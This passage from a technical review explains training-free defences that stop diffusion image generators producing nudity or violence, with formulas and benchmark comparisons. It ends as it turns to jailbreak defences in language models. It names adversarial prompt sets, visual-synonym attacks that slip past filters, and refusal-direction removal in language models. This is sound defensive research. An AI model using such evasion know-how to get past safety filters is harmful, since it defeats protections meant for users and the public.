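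$$\alpha_{\text{intro}} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \varphi^{*} - \Phi_t^{\text{safe}} \rVert_F}{\lVert \Phi_t - \Phi_t^{\text{safe}} \rVert_F}$$

Here $\varphi^{*}$ is the final set of maps. In the example, the distance to the reference falls from 0.62 to 0.15, so the ratio is 0.75. A ratio near 1 means a strong correction, and one near 0 means hardly any. Azam and colleagues contradict this in their results by calling 0.25 the strong setting and 0.5 the light one. But when describing the experiments they pair a larger $\lambda$ with a larger ratio, as the definition implies, so the labels in the results are probably swapped. An operator would set $\lambda$, because the ratio is an outcome of the search.

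The safe reference is the least clear part of the method. Azam and colleagues say only that it is "readily available from the base model". They tested the defence on FLUX.1-dev with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for explicit images. The reference might therefore be the attention of FLUX.1-dev without the adapter, on the same prompt. Only an operator who has the clean model could use such a reference, and that operator could often generate the image without the adapter instead. The clean model is not reliably safe either. In the tests of *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation*, it produced nudity for 207 of 854 sexual prompts.

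If the reference came from a harmless prompt instead, it would correspond to a different picture, perhaps with the person on the other side of the frame, and the coherence term would pull the layout toward that picture. Running the method with only the coherence term, and then with only the safety penalty, would show how much the method depends on the reference.

On I2P, the defence lowered the share of images in which NudeNet found nudity from 56.3% to 39.6%. On SneakyPrompts, a set of adversarial prompts, the share fell only from 81.5% to 70.5%. The best rival, an erasure method called MCE, reached 47.2% on I2P and 72.5% on SneakyPrompts, just two points behind on the latter. Azam and colleagues also checked the images with Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, which flagged 1.7% of the defended I2P images, down from 8.1%. But 8.1% is implausibly low for an adapter trained to produce explicit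 images, so Qwen-VL probably missed many of them, and the NudeNet figures are the safer guide.

### Changing only the unsafe region

The harmful part of an image may be small, such as a patch of blood on a large street. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation*, published in June 2026, introduces the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR), which searches for such parts as the image is generated. Because UVR examines the output, it works whether the harm came from the prompt or from a reference picture.

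Its designers first generate a few images of the forbidden concept and use a segmentation tool to mark the unsafe area. They store the attention output of each patch in that area at the last denoising step. These stored vectors, called anchors, form a set $\mathcal{O}_u$. In a new run, UVR flags patch $i$ if its attention output $O_t(i)$ is similar enough to the anchors on average:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}_u|}\sum_{o\,\in\,\mathcal{O}_u}\frac{O_t(i)\cdot o}{\sqrt{D}} \ \ge\ \tau$$

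UVR then discards isolated flagged patches and keeps the connected areas with the highest scores. The 29 anchors from two images worked almost as well as 125 anchors from eight images. An automatic search on test prompts sets the threshold $\tau$ separately for each concept. With these thresholds, UVR flagged part of the picture in 6% of ordinary images for nudity and 18% for weapons.

For each flagged patch, UVR changes what attention delivers:

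$$O_t(i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\sum_j \text{softmax}_j\big(\lambda_{ij}\,a_{ij}\big)\,V_j \ +\ \alpha\,\epsilon$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the scaled score between patch $i$ and token $j$, $\lambda_{ij}$ raises or lowers it, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. When $j$ belongs to the text or the reference picture, $\lambda_{ij}$ is 0.2 if patch $i$ is in the core of the unsafe region and 0.4 if it is around the edge. When $j$ is a safe patch of the new image, $\lambda_{ij}$ is 1.05, so the unsafe patch attends more to its surroundings.

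Suppose an unsafe patch has a score of 4 with a nude patch in the reference picture, 2 with a safe patch nearby and 1 with a word of the instruction. Before the change, the reference patch gets 84% of the attention, the safe patch 11% and the word 4%. Afterwards the shares are about 19%, 70% and 11%. The word's share rises even though its score falls, because the reference patch's score falls much further. Multiplying by 0.2 also raises negative scores, a side effect SafeCA shares when it scales keys.

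Editing depends mainly on this reweighting, while generation from a prompt depends on the noise. For generation, UVR sets $\alpha$ to 0.999, which replaces nearly all of the core patches' attention output, but only in the first steps. In an ablation on the Unsafe-1K prompts for nudity, removing the noise raised the rate of harmful images from 9.3% to 39.4%, close to the 43.2% with no defence.

UVR stops early because of what the paper calls self-repair. Once the text has set the scene, image patches attend mostly to one another, and the later steps treat a disturbed patch as noise and fill it in to match the surrounding picture, ideally with clothing or an empty wall. Starting early also helps, because the noise leaves in place a patch's running activation, which holds the least unsafe content at the beginning. In editing, the reference picture would keep restoring the unsafe content, so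 UVR continues to weaken attention in later steps.

Adding noise at every step lowered the rate further, to 0.8%. This setting is not necessarily better, because it leaves no steps for repair and a ruined patch also counts as safe. The CLIP score barely changed on ordinary captions, where the nudity mask rarely appears. For weapons, which UVR often detects by mistake, noise at every step lowered the score from 31.31 to 30.02.

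*Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* reports its main safety results on FLUX.1-dev. Unsafe images fell from 449 to 97 out of 1,039 on Unsafe-1K, which combines explicit subjects with style words that help them get past filters. On the 854 sexual prompts from I2P, the count fell from 207 to 40. For editing with unsafe reference pictures from Unsafe-1K, it fell from 402 to 151, so more than a third of the unsafe edits remained. The abstract gives a 91% "erase rate" for generation, but this is the share of all prompts that gave no detected nudity, which is already 57% without any defence.

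Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCtrl*, had used a detected region in a different way, on Stable Diffusion 2.1. This model has a U-Net with ordinary cross-attention, so their results do not show that the method would work with joint attention. SafeCtrl learns a few artificial tokens that stand for unsafe concepts and measures how strongly each part of the image attends to them. It combines this with the image's attention to itself, which spreads the warning to related parts, and averages the mask $M$ with earlier ones to keep it steady:

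$$\bar{M}_t = 0.3\,\bar{M}_{t-1} + 0.7\,M_t$$

For suppression, SafeCtrl computes a second cross-attention output $Z'$ from the same prompt, using its own key and value matrices, and blends it with the original output $Z$:

$$Z_{\text{new}} = (1-\bar{M}_t)\odot Z + \bar{M}_t\odot Z'$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each location is multiplied separately. Where the mask is 0.9, nine tenths of the output comes from the safe version, and where it is 0, the output is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues claim that safe areas remain entirely untouched. This is true within a single layer, but later layers mix information between regions, so changing a person's body can still alter the background.

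Direct preference optimisation trains the new matrices on pairs of images, one safe and one unsafe. It rewards the altered model for denoising the safe image better than a frozen copy does, and the unsafe image worse. The training covers whole images, and the mask restricts the effect only when the model runs. The preference pairs therefore don't need outlines of the unsafe areas, but the detector needs them for about 10 images per concept.

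On I2P, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell from 586 to 55. Applying the same suppression everywhere reduced the count to 48, but FID rose from 12.14 to 20.69 and the CLIP score fell from 31.54 to 30.53. Restricting the suppression to a region therefore preserved much more of the picture but left seven more detections. FID here seems to measure distance from the undefended model's own images, because that model has no FID score.

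SafeCtrl acts late in denoising, while UVR acts early. Zhang and colleagues chose the late steps because their detector outlined cars, horses and faces poorly until roughly the last fifth of denoising. UVR can work with a rougher region, but it needs the remaining steps for repair. Starting early could make UVR weaker against visual synonyms such as spilled red paint, which Huang and colleagues found to be close to harmless prompts in the first steps. If the blood-like pattern appears only after the noise has stopped, UVR may miss it. SafeCtrl would still be active at that stage, but it would have fewer steps left to change the scene.

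### Rotating queries and keys

A defence can also leave the size of every vector alone and change how well queries match keys. FLUX.1 already rotates these vectors to represent position, a technique called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. With $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, the score depends only on the distance between two positions:

$$(R_m q)^{\top}(R_n k) = q^{\top}R_{n-m}\,k$$

All text tokens in FLUX.1 have position 0, so RoPE does not rotate them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave them random positions in *SafeRoPE*. Simple harmless prompts mostly still worked, but nudity, violence and some artistic styles often failed to appear. Random rotation could also damage the images generated from complicated harmless prompts, so they looked for a rotation that depends on risk.

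For each attention head, they collect the queries of unsafe subject words and use SVD to find the few directions $U$ that account for most of them. They do the same for keys. The risk score of a new query is the share of its squared length that lies in this unsafe subspace:

$$s(q) = \frac{\lVert U^{\top}q \rVert^2}{\lVert q \rVert^2}$$

SVD on unsafe words alone could pick up directions that all words share. Yang and colleagues therefore also score harmless prompts, and keep a head only if the share of vectors with a score above 0.7 is at least 50 percentage points higher for unsafe prompts. In the heads that remain, they rotate the part of the query inside the subspace:

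$$\tilde{q} = U\exp\big(s(q)\,A\big)\,U^{\top}q + \big(I - UU^{\top}\big)q$$

$A$ is a small learned matrix with $A^{\top} = -A$, so $\exp(s(q)A)$ is always a rotation. A score of 0 gives no rotation and a score of 1 gives the largest.

In an invented example, the subspace is the first two coordinates and $A$ stands for a quarter turn. The query (3, 4, 5) has a squared length of 50, of which 25 lies in the subspace, so its score is 0.5 and it turns by 45 degrees. The result is about (−0.71, 4.95, 5), and its match with the key (3, 4, 0) falls from 25 to 17.7. If that key also turned by 45 degrees, the match would return to 25, so the defence works only when queries and keys turn by different amounts.

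Separate matrices for text and image tokens, which should make such differences easier to learn, reduced unsafe images only when combined with a weak initial rotation for image tokens. With this full version, 15.4% of Unsafe-1K prompts still gave unsafe images, compared with 24.2% with one shared matrix. Separate matrices alone gave 26.3%, and a shared matrix with much weaker rotation for image tokens gave 29.0%.

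Training increases the difference between the original and rotated models' velocities on unsafe prompts and limits it on ordinary captions. Yang and colleagues write this as a search among the rotations that change the velocity least on ordinary captions for the one that changes it most on unsafe prompts. Strictly, having no rotation changes it least, so in practice training has to balance the two aims. Training also rewards any change on unsafe prompts, even if the result is a ruined image or a different unsafe one.

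On FLUX.1-dev, SafeRoPE reduced the unsafe rate on Unsafe-1K from 38.8% to 15.4%, while random rotations reduced it only to 35.2%. Unsafe-1K also supplied the training prompts, so some of this gain may come from having trained on them. On I2P, the rate fell from 10.3% to 7.0%. EraseAnything, which fine-tunes the model, reached 7.5%, or about four more unsafe images out of 854. When Yang and colleagues applied the learned rotations to FLUX.1-schnell without retraining, the rate on Unsafe-1K fell from 41.9% to 23.6%, compared with 14.6% for rotations trained on that model.

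UVR and SafeRoPE come from largely the same team, and both papers use Unsafe-1K with a NudeNet threshold of 0.65. Four rival methods have identical rates on it in the two papers. UVR's rate is 9.3% and SafeRoPE's is 15.4%, but the undefended model's rate also differs, at 43.2% in one paper and 38.8% in the other. The difference is larger on I2P, at 24.2% and 10.3% for the same number of prompts. Until someone explains these differences, UVR's lower rate is weak evidence that it is the better defence.

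### What each method changes and leaves alone

| Method | What it alters | What it needs in advance | What it does not alter directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCA | Keys and values of prompt tokens | Statistics from harmless prompts | Attention between image patches |
| Introspective Attention Modulation | Whole attention maps | A classifier trained on labelled maps, and a safe reference | Value vectors |
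| UVR | Attention into one image region, plus noise there | Anchors from about two unsafe images, and a threshold | Patches outside the region |
| SafeCtrl | Cross-attention output in one image region | A trained detector and trained key and value matrices | Locations where the mask is 0 |
| SafeRoPE | Direction of queries and keys in selected heads | Unsafe subspaces and trained rotations | Value vectors and all other heads |

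All five methods leave the model's original weights unchanged, but "training-free" describes them only loosely. Azam and colleagues use it for a method that needs a classifier trained on labelled examples. UVR fits the term best, since a new concept requires only a few pictures and a search for the threshold.

The preparation also limits what each method can detect. SafeRoPE builds its subspaces from explicit subject words, so a prompt about red paint may produce low risk scores even if the picture looks like blood. UVR and SafeCtrl compare parts of the image with examples of the harm, which should help when a harmlessly worded prompt produces a harmful image, but could also lead them to remove harmless things that look like blood, such as ketchup.

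## How does activation suppression work in image generators?

Activation suppression shrinks, removes or reverses the part of an activation that carries harmful content. It edits a vector the model has already computed, whereas SafeCA and the other attention methods change how tokens exchange information. A suppression method therefore needs a direction along which to edit the vector and a rule for how large the edit should be.

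### Removing a direction

Suppose $\hat{a}$ is a vector of length 1 that points towards harmful content. The simplest way to remove that content from an activation $v$ is projection, which subtracts the part of $v$ that lies along $\hat{a}$:

$$v' = v - (v^{\top}\hat{a})\,\hat{a}$$

If $v = (3, 9.54)$, which has length 10, and $\hat{a} = (1, 0)$, their dot product is 3, and projecting out $\hat{a}$ leaves (0, 9.54). The cosine between the vector and $\hat{a}$ falls from 0.3 to 0. The second coordinate, which stands for everything else in the activation, stays the same. Arditi and colleagues used this operation to stop language models from refusing.

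Projection removes the harmful part of one activation, but other heads and later steps can add it back. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes projection too weak against visual synonyms. Their defence, AEGIS, uses what they call repulsion, which pushes the activation past zero to the side opposite the harmful direction.

### Repulsion in AEGIS

AEGIS acts on the vector $v$ that a selected attention head adds to its layer's output. The direction $\hat{a}$ comes from the vector that the same head produces for the anchor, an openly harmful prompt such as "A photo of a nude person". The rule is

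$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \alpha\, w\, \lVert v\rVert\, \hat{a}, \qquad w = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\cos(v, \hat{a})}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, $w$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is the cosine at which the gate is fully open. If the cosine is zero or negative, the activation stays as it is.

For the vector above, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the gate is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The rule subtracts 1 × 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the part along the anchor goes from 3 to −2, whereas projection would reduce it to 0. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the gate equals the cosine whenever the cosine is positive, and the rule is then the same as projection.

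Huang and colleagues chose far stronger settings, with $\beta = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 6$ for nudity and 4.5 for violence. With the nudity settings, the part along the anchor would go from 3 to −57. The new vector would be almost six times as long as the old one and point almost directly away from the anchor.

A $\beta$ of 0.01 also makes the gate almost a switch, since any cosine above 0.01 opens it fully. Even two vectors with 1,280 entries that point in random directions have a cosine above 0.01 more than a third of the time. The choice of heads therefore probably explains much of why harmless prompts are spared. AEGIS uses heads chosen because harmless prompts resemble the anchor less there, and the same intervention on random heads ruined the pictures.

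Huang and colleagues also report that AEGIS resembles projection and leaves harmful content behind as $\beta$ approaches 1. That is true only if $\alpha$ is also 1. If they kept $\alpha$ at 6 when they varied $\beta$, the rule at $\beta = 1$ would subtract six times as much as projection and take the example from 3 to −15. A direct comparison with projection on the same heads would show whether repulsion is necessary.

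### How well AEGIS works on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Huang and colleagues compared AEGIS with 16 other defences. Each row of the table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, for AEGIS and the best of the other defences.

| Concept | Attack prompts | No defence | AEGIS | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | I2P | 45 | 2 | 3 (AdvUnlearn, ConceptPrune) |
| Nudity | MMA-Diffusion | 73 | 1 | 4 (SafeGen) |
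| Nudity | Ring-A-Bell | 94 | 9 | 1 (AdvUnlearn) |
| Nudity | Visual synonyms | 98 | 3 | 11 (ConceptPrune) |
| Violence | I2P | 13 | 1 | 1 (SDID) |
| Violence | Ring-A-Bell | 49 | 3 | 4 (SafeClip) |
| Violence | Visual synonyms | 65 | 0 | 5 (SafeClip, SLD-Strong) |

Among the competing methods, ConceptPrune deletes neurons, SafeGen retrains the self-attention layers, and SafeClip retrains the text encoder. SDID shifts an activation in the middle of the network, and SLD steers each denoising step away from an unsafe concept.

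Three other methods did better than AEGIS on the Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity. The rate was 1% for AdvUnlearn, 4% for Receler, which adds a small erasing module to the network, and 6% for CAD, which disables attention heads linked to the concept. With 95 prompts, the gap between AEGIS and CAD is about three images. NudeNet found breasts, buttocks or genitals seven times in the AEGIS images, three times each for Receler and CAD, and never for AdvUnlearn, so the strict list of body parts does not explain AEGIS's higher rate.

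AEGIS had an advantage on visual synonyms, because its designers used 60 per concept to choose its heads, while the rival methods had not been trained on any. Huang and colleagues checked this by retraining some rivals with the same kind of prompt. For nudity, the attack success rate on visual synonyms then fell from 80% to 0% for ESD and from 17% to 0% for AdvUnlearn, both below the 3% for AEGIS. The researchers argue that such gains reduce image quality. This was true of ESD, but AdvUnlearn's CLIP score and FID both improved, although they remained slightly worse than those of AEGIS.

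The low rates on I2P and MMA-Diffusion are therefore better evidence for the method, since neither set helped to choose the heads.

### Finding a cleaner direction

The anchor in AEGIS is a whole prompt, so its vector can also represent harmless content. Suppose a head uses one coordinate for "person" and another for "nudity", and the anchor "A photo of a nude person" produces (4, 3). A clothed person produces (10, 0), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the anchor, so the gate would open fully on a harmless picture. If the defender first subtracts the vector for "a photo of a person", (4, 0), the remaining direction is (0, 3), and the clothed person's vector has a cosine of 0 with it.

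SHIFT, which Konovalova and colleagues published in April 2026, builds its directions from such differences. For nudity it uses 135 pairs of prompts, such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity". Both prompts in a pair start from the same noise. After each double-stream block of FLUX.1, it records the activation of every text token and averages the differences:

$$\Delta_{j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(X^{+}_{k,j} - X^{-}_{k,j}\right), \qquad v_{j} = \frac{\Delta_{j}}{\lVert\Delta_{j}\rVert}$$

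In prompt pair $k$, the activation of token $j$ is $X^{+}_{k,j}$ for the prompt that names the concept and $X^{-}_{k,j}$ for the neutral prompt. Each token position in each block has its own unit direction $v_j$.

SHIFT acts on the running activation after a block because correcting only the block's update would leave earlier contributions in place. In an invented example with single numbers, a neutral prompt enters a block at 2 and the block adds 1, giving 3. The prompt with the concept enters at 5 and the block adds 3, giving 8. Correcting only the update replaces the added 3 with 1 and gives 6, which is still 3 too high because the prompts already differed by 3 when they entered the block. Subtracting the full difference between the outputs, 8 − 3 = 5, gives 3, the same as the neutral prompt.

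This argument applies to one block in isolation, but SHIFT steers all 19 double-stream blocks. An activation that reaches the second block has already lost some of the concept, so subtracting the full difference again could overshoot. The choice of strength is therefore important.

### How SHIFT sets its strength

SHIFT multiplies a base strength $\gamma$ by two factors:

$$\alpha = \gamma\,\eta\,c, \qquad c = \text{clip}\big(\cos(e_{\text{prompt}}, e_{\text{concept}}),\ 0,\ 0.15\big), \qquad \eta \approx \min\left(\frac{p}{1-p},\ 20\right)$$

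The cosine gate $c$ compares the CLIP vectors of the prompt and the concept's name once per prompt. The classifier factor $\eta$ depends on $p$, the probability that the concept is still present in the block's text activations. The factor is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and 9 when $p$ is 0.9. SHIFT then replaces each token's activation $X_j$ with $X_j - \alpha v_j$ and rescales the result to the original length of $X_j$. AEGIS does not rescale, which is why its vectors can grow so much.

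With $\gamma = 250$ and $p = 0.5$, a prompt with a cosine similarity of 0.04 to "nudity" gets a strength of 10. One with a cosine of 0.20 reaches the cap and gets 37.5, and one with a negative cosine gets 0.

The classifier probably prevents some overshooting. In a test that removed the cartoon dog Snoopy with $\gamma = 225$, every prompt that named Snoopy reached the cap on $c$, which gives a strength of 33.75 before the classifier is applied. The reported strength was 27.95, which implies a factor of about 0.83 and a classifier probability of about 45%. The classifiers had perfectly separated prompts with and without Snoopy before any steering, so the probability was probably this low because earlier blocks had already removed part of Snoopy from the activations.

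FLUX.1 also receives a summary vector of the whole prompt, which influences every block. SHIFT steers this vector too, but this has little effect on its own. In another Snoopy test, steering the vector alone lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.0 to 26.5, while adding the token directions lowered it to 18.7.

### What SHIFT achieved

On I2P with FLUX.1-schnell, SHIFT reduced NudeNet's detections of exposed body parts from 612 to 105. Within those totals, detections of breasts and genitals fell from 200 to 34.

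On FLUX.1-schnell, the best alternative to SHIFT was Concept Ablation, a fine-tuning method that left 342 detections. The results were much closer on FLUX.1-dev, where SHIFT reduced the count from 605 to 152 and the weight-editing method UCE reduced it to 173.

Konovalova and colleagues compute each direction at the first denoising step and reuse it at every later step. In the Snoopy test on the four-step FLUX.1-schnell, this worked as well as computing a separate direction for each step. They take this as a sign that the model represents concepts stably over time.

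Their other measurements suggest instead that an outdated direction does little harm because the directions drift apart in the last two steps, when the text tokens hardly affect the picture. Steering only the first two steps lowered the Snoopy score to 18.8, almost the full effect, while steering only the last two had hardly any effect, leaving it at 26.5. A related study that Konovalova and colleagues cite estimates that the text tokens' share of influence on the picture falls from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last.

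Directions from FLUX.1-schnell also worked on FLUX.1-dev, where they left 156 detections, compared with 152 for directions from FLUX.1-dev itself. An operator could therefore prepare a defence on FLUX.1-schnell, which is faster.

The cosine gate depends on the wording of the prompt, so SHIFT should be weaker against visual synonyms. If a prompt describes spilled red paint, $c$ could be small or zero no matter how violent the picture looks. SHIFT does more than match keywords, though. On FLUX.1-dev, nudity detections fell by about 73% for I2P prompts that don't name nudity, compared with about 90% for the 72 of 4,703 that do, by a generous definition. But many of the prompts that don't name nudity still have a sexual theme that CLIP can recognise, whereas an attacker using visual synonyms tries to avoid one.

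### Moving towards a safe example

Pushing an activation away from harmful content can leave it in a region that corresponds to no recognisable picture. *Dynamic Eraser for Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Gong, 2026) proposes Dynamic Semantic Steering (DSS), which moves the activation towards harmless examples that resemble the request.

DSS finds these examples automatically. It encodes a set of harmful prompts, locates the point where they cluster most densely, and moves outwards to the boundary where the density levels off. It then searches a large pool of harmless captions for those closest to that boundary.

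During generation, DSS reads $f$, the average output of the first cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net. It compares $f$ with $C_S$, the average for harmful prompts, and $C_N$, a weighted average for the harmless captions that gives more weight to those closest to the current prompt:

$$S = \frac{\cos(f, C_S)}{\cos(f, C_S) + \cos(f, C_N)}$$

If the cosines are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. DSS intervenes when the score exceeds a threshold halfway between the highest score among harmless calibration prompts and the lowest among harmful ones. Since only two prompts determine the threshold, one odd example in either group can move it considerably.

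The correction follows the line from the harmful average to the harmless one. At each layer that it corrects, DSS adds $a\,(C_N - C_S)$ to the activation, again written $f$, and chooses the number $a$ that minimises

$$\lVert f_{\text{new}} - C_N\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f_{\text{new}} - f\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards closeness to the harmless average and the second rewards a small change. The solution is

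$$a = \frac{(f - C_N)^{\top}(C_S - C_N)}{(1+\lambda)\,\lVert C_S - C_N\rVert^2}$$

Suppose $C_S = (5, 1)$, $C_N = (1, 1)$ and $f = (4, 6)$. With $\lambda = 0$, $a$ is 12/16 = 0.75 and the new activation is (1, 6). Its first coordinate matches the harmless average and its second is unchanged. With $\lambda = 1$, the activation moves half as far, to (2.5, 6). DSS is therefore a form of projection that stops at a harmless value instead of zero, and unlike AEGIS, it never pushes an activation past that value.

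DSS corrects the encoded prompt and the cross-attention layers in the middle and later parts of the U-Net. Both corrections are needed to block nudity completely. Sexual content appeared in 9.4% of images when Gong corrected only the encoded prompt, 16.7% with only the cross-attention layers corrected, and 0% with both.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DSS has an average erasure rate of 91.0%. This is the relative fall in the share of images that contain a concept, averaged over nine concepts. Some of these are unrelated to safety, such as cats, cars and the styles of Van Gogh and Monet, which all had rates above 96%. For violence, the share fell only from 85.0% to 35.5%, an erasure rate of 58%. Three other methods in Gong's comparison left violence in fewer images, including Latent Guard, a prompt filter, at 24.0%. Optimised attack prompts produced sexual images 97.0% of the time without a defence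 and 2.5% with DSS, but that test did not include violence.

### Sparse autoencoders

A harmful direction can overlap with harmless ones, and a projection then damages both. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Its encoder $E$ converts an activation $a$ into a list of feature strengths, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned direction per feature. Training minimises

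$$\lVert a - D(E(a))\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert E(a)\rVert_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which favours few active features. Most sparse autoencoders have many more features than the activation has entries, and the strengths usually cannot be negative.

Suppose an activation has three entries and the autoencoder has learned four features: "red" (1, 0, 0), "liquid" (0, 1, 0), "street" (0, 0, 1) and "blood" (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3, 4, 2) could be red 3, liquid 4 and street 2, with a total of 9, or blood 5 and street 2, with a total of 7. The penalty favours the smaller total, so it favours blood and street. A defender can then clamp the blood feature, which means fixing it at a chosen value. Clamping it at 0 and decoding gives (0, 0, 2), which represents a street without blood.

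For a red car in a street, with activation (3, 0, 2), the autoencoder uses the "red" and "street" features, so clamping "blood" changes nothing. Projecting out the blood direction would give (1.92, −1.44, 2) and weaken the red of the car. However, ketchup on a street would produce the same activation in this example as blood on a street, (3, 4, 2), so clamping "blood" would remove the ketchup too. A sparse autoencoder can separate two things only if the model's activations differ between them.

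SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) applies this to the U-Net of Stable Diffusion by clamping the features linked to a forbidden concept. In tests by Huang and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it lowered the attack success rate for nudity from 45% to 11% on I2P, but only from 73% to 58% on MMA-Diffusion, from 94% to 64% on Ring-A-Bell and from 98% to 70% on visual synonyms. Huang and colleagues suggest that methods like SAeUron choose their features using openly harmful prompts and miss the features that disguised prompts activate. Because they have a competing method, Cywiński and Deja might have found better settings for SAeUron than they did.

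### Sparse features in diffusion transformers

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) presents SafeDIG, which uses sparse autoencoders in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Harmful meaning may appear first in the encoded text, then in the blocks that combine text and image, and finally in the blocks that settle textures and layout. SafeDIG scores candidate positions in all three places before it trains any autoencoder. A position scores well if its activations relate clearly to the harmful category and to the image, and if steering there has a stable effect with few drawbacks.

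The autoencoder learns from differences between activations for safe prompts and their harmful counterparts. To cover a new kind of harm, SafeDIG keeps the encoder and retrains only the decoder on a small number of examples. During generation it can use one of two operations:

$$\text{Blend:}\ \ a' = (1-\beta)\,a + \beta\,\hat{a}_{\text{safe}} \qquad\qquad \text{Repel:}\ \ a' = a - \gamma\,(\hat{a}_{\text{harm}} - a)$$

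Here $\hat{a}_{\text{safe}}$ is the activation rebuilt by the retrained decoder, $\hat{a}_{\text{harm}}$ is the activation rebuilt from the harmful features alone, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength. Blend moves the activation towards $\hat{a}_{\text{safe}}$, while Repel is meant to move it away from the harmful features.

Taken literally, the Repel formula strengthens the harmless part of the activation instead of subtracting the harmful part. For the street with blood, $a = (3, 4, 2)$ and $\hat{a}_{\text{harm}} = (3, 4, 0)$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the result is (3, 4, 3), so the blood is unchanged and the street is stronger. This can still help, because the blood is now a smaller share of the activation and later layers usually rescale their input. But when no harmful feature is active, the formula enlarges the whole activation by half. SafeDIG limits the size of its changes, which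 may hide this problem. Subtracting $\gamma\,\hat{a}_{\text{harm}}$ instead would avoid it.

Xue and colleagues generated 10 images for each I2P prompt. They counted an image as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, flagged it. The table gives the percentage of images that were unsafe and the percentage of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image.

| Model | Defence | Unsafe images | Prompts with an unsafe image |
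|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 24.7 | 54.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | SAeUron | 21.0 | 57.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | SafeDIG | 11.5 | 38.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | None | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SAeUron | 39.6 | 84.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SafeDIG | 25.7 | 55.4 |

SAeUron lowered the share of unsafe images but raised the share of prompts that produced at least one. This can happen when a defence spreads failures more evenly across prompts. Suppose two prompts generate 10 images each. If one gives 8 unsafe images and the other gives none, 40% of the images are unsafe and half the prompts produced an unsafe image. If the counts change to 3 and 2, only 25% of the images are unsafe, but both prompts produced some. The share of prompts matters more when an attacker can try again. With SafeDIG, more than a third of the prompts for FLUX.1-dev still produced at least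 one unsafe image.

SafeDIG had learned from the other six I2P categories, so sexual content was a new kind of harm for it. On FLUX.1-dev, the share of unsafe images in that category fell from 16.5% to 8.0%, which is about the same proportional drop as overall, so the retrained decoder seems to work. Comparisons with rival methods are less reliable, because Xue and colleagues had to adapt those methods to diffusion transformers. With SAFREE, for example, FLUX.1-dev produced more unsafe images than it did without any defence.

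### Fixed, gated and per-token strength

A fixed strength shifts activations by the same amount for every input, while a gate adjusts that amount. The table compares four rules on an activation of length 10, giving its component along the harmful direction before and after each is applied. The figures are calculated from the formulas.

| Before | Projection | Fixed push of 5 | Gate with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.6$ | Gate with AEGIS's nudity settings |
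|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −6 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −4.5 | −0.3 | −59.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −57 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | −2 | −52 |

The fixed push changes a weak match, which is probably harmless, as much as a strong, clearly harmful one, and it leaves some harm in the strongest case. The gate with $\beta = 0.6$ barely changes weak matches and pushes strong ones past zero. With AEGIS's own settings, however, weak and strong matches get the same push.

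Konovalova and colleagues compared SHIFT with and without the cosine gate. Without the gate, a constant strength of 30 left 85 nudity detections, compared with 105 with the gate, but raised FID on ordinary captions by 0.67 instead of 0.28. A defender who cares only about nudity might accept that. The gate mainly helps with harmless prompts. It stayed fully closed for 44% to 77% of ordinary captions, depending on the category of harm.

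The SHIFT paper describes the gate as essential when suppressing several concepts at once. SHIFT then adds together the directions for seven kinds of harmful content, each with its own gate. On FLUX.1-schnell, the share of inappropriate images on I2P fell from 40.6% to 14.0%. But these directions are nearly parallel, with an average cosine of 0.89 among six of the categories. Two pushes of 10 at that angle add up to about 19, compared with 14 at right angles. A prompt that opens several gates therefore gets a much stronger push along what is almost a single direction for inappropriate content.

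SHIFT uses a separate direction for each text token but only one strength per block. Separate directions seem to help. In a variant of SHIFT that steers attention outputs, they lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.3 to 15.9, while a single averaged direction lowered it only to 22.8. FLUX.1 has 512 text positions, and a short prompt such as "a girl on a beach, nudity" fills only a few, so most of the directions apply to padding. If padding carries part of a prompt's meaning in FLUX.1, as it does in Stable Diffusion, steering the padding could explain some of the advantage of separate directions.

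SafeCA computes a separate strength for each token. In a request for a bloody street, it could weaken "bloody" and spare "street", whereas SHIFT pushes both equally hard. But SHIFT's classifier averages all the tokens before it estimates whether the concept is present, so it can respond to a meaning spread across several tokens, even if no single token stands out. A defence could use the average to decide whether to act and the individual tokens to decide where.

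## How are activations changed to stop jailbreaks in language models?

A chat model can refuse a request in writing, and most defences in language models are designed to restore the refusal that a jailbreak has prevented. An image generator has to return a picture, so a defence inside it is usually meant to produce a safe version of the scene, such as a crime scene without the blood.

A model usually refuses a jailbroken request once the jailbreak is removed, so a defender can compare the model's activations with and without the jailbreak and try to undo the difference.

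### Adding one direction and subtracting another

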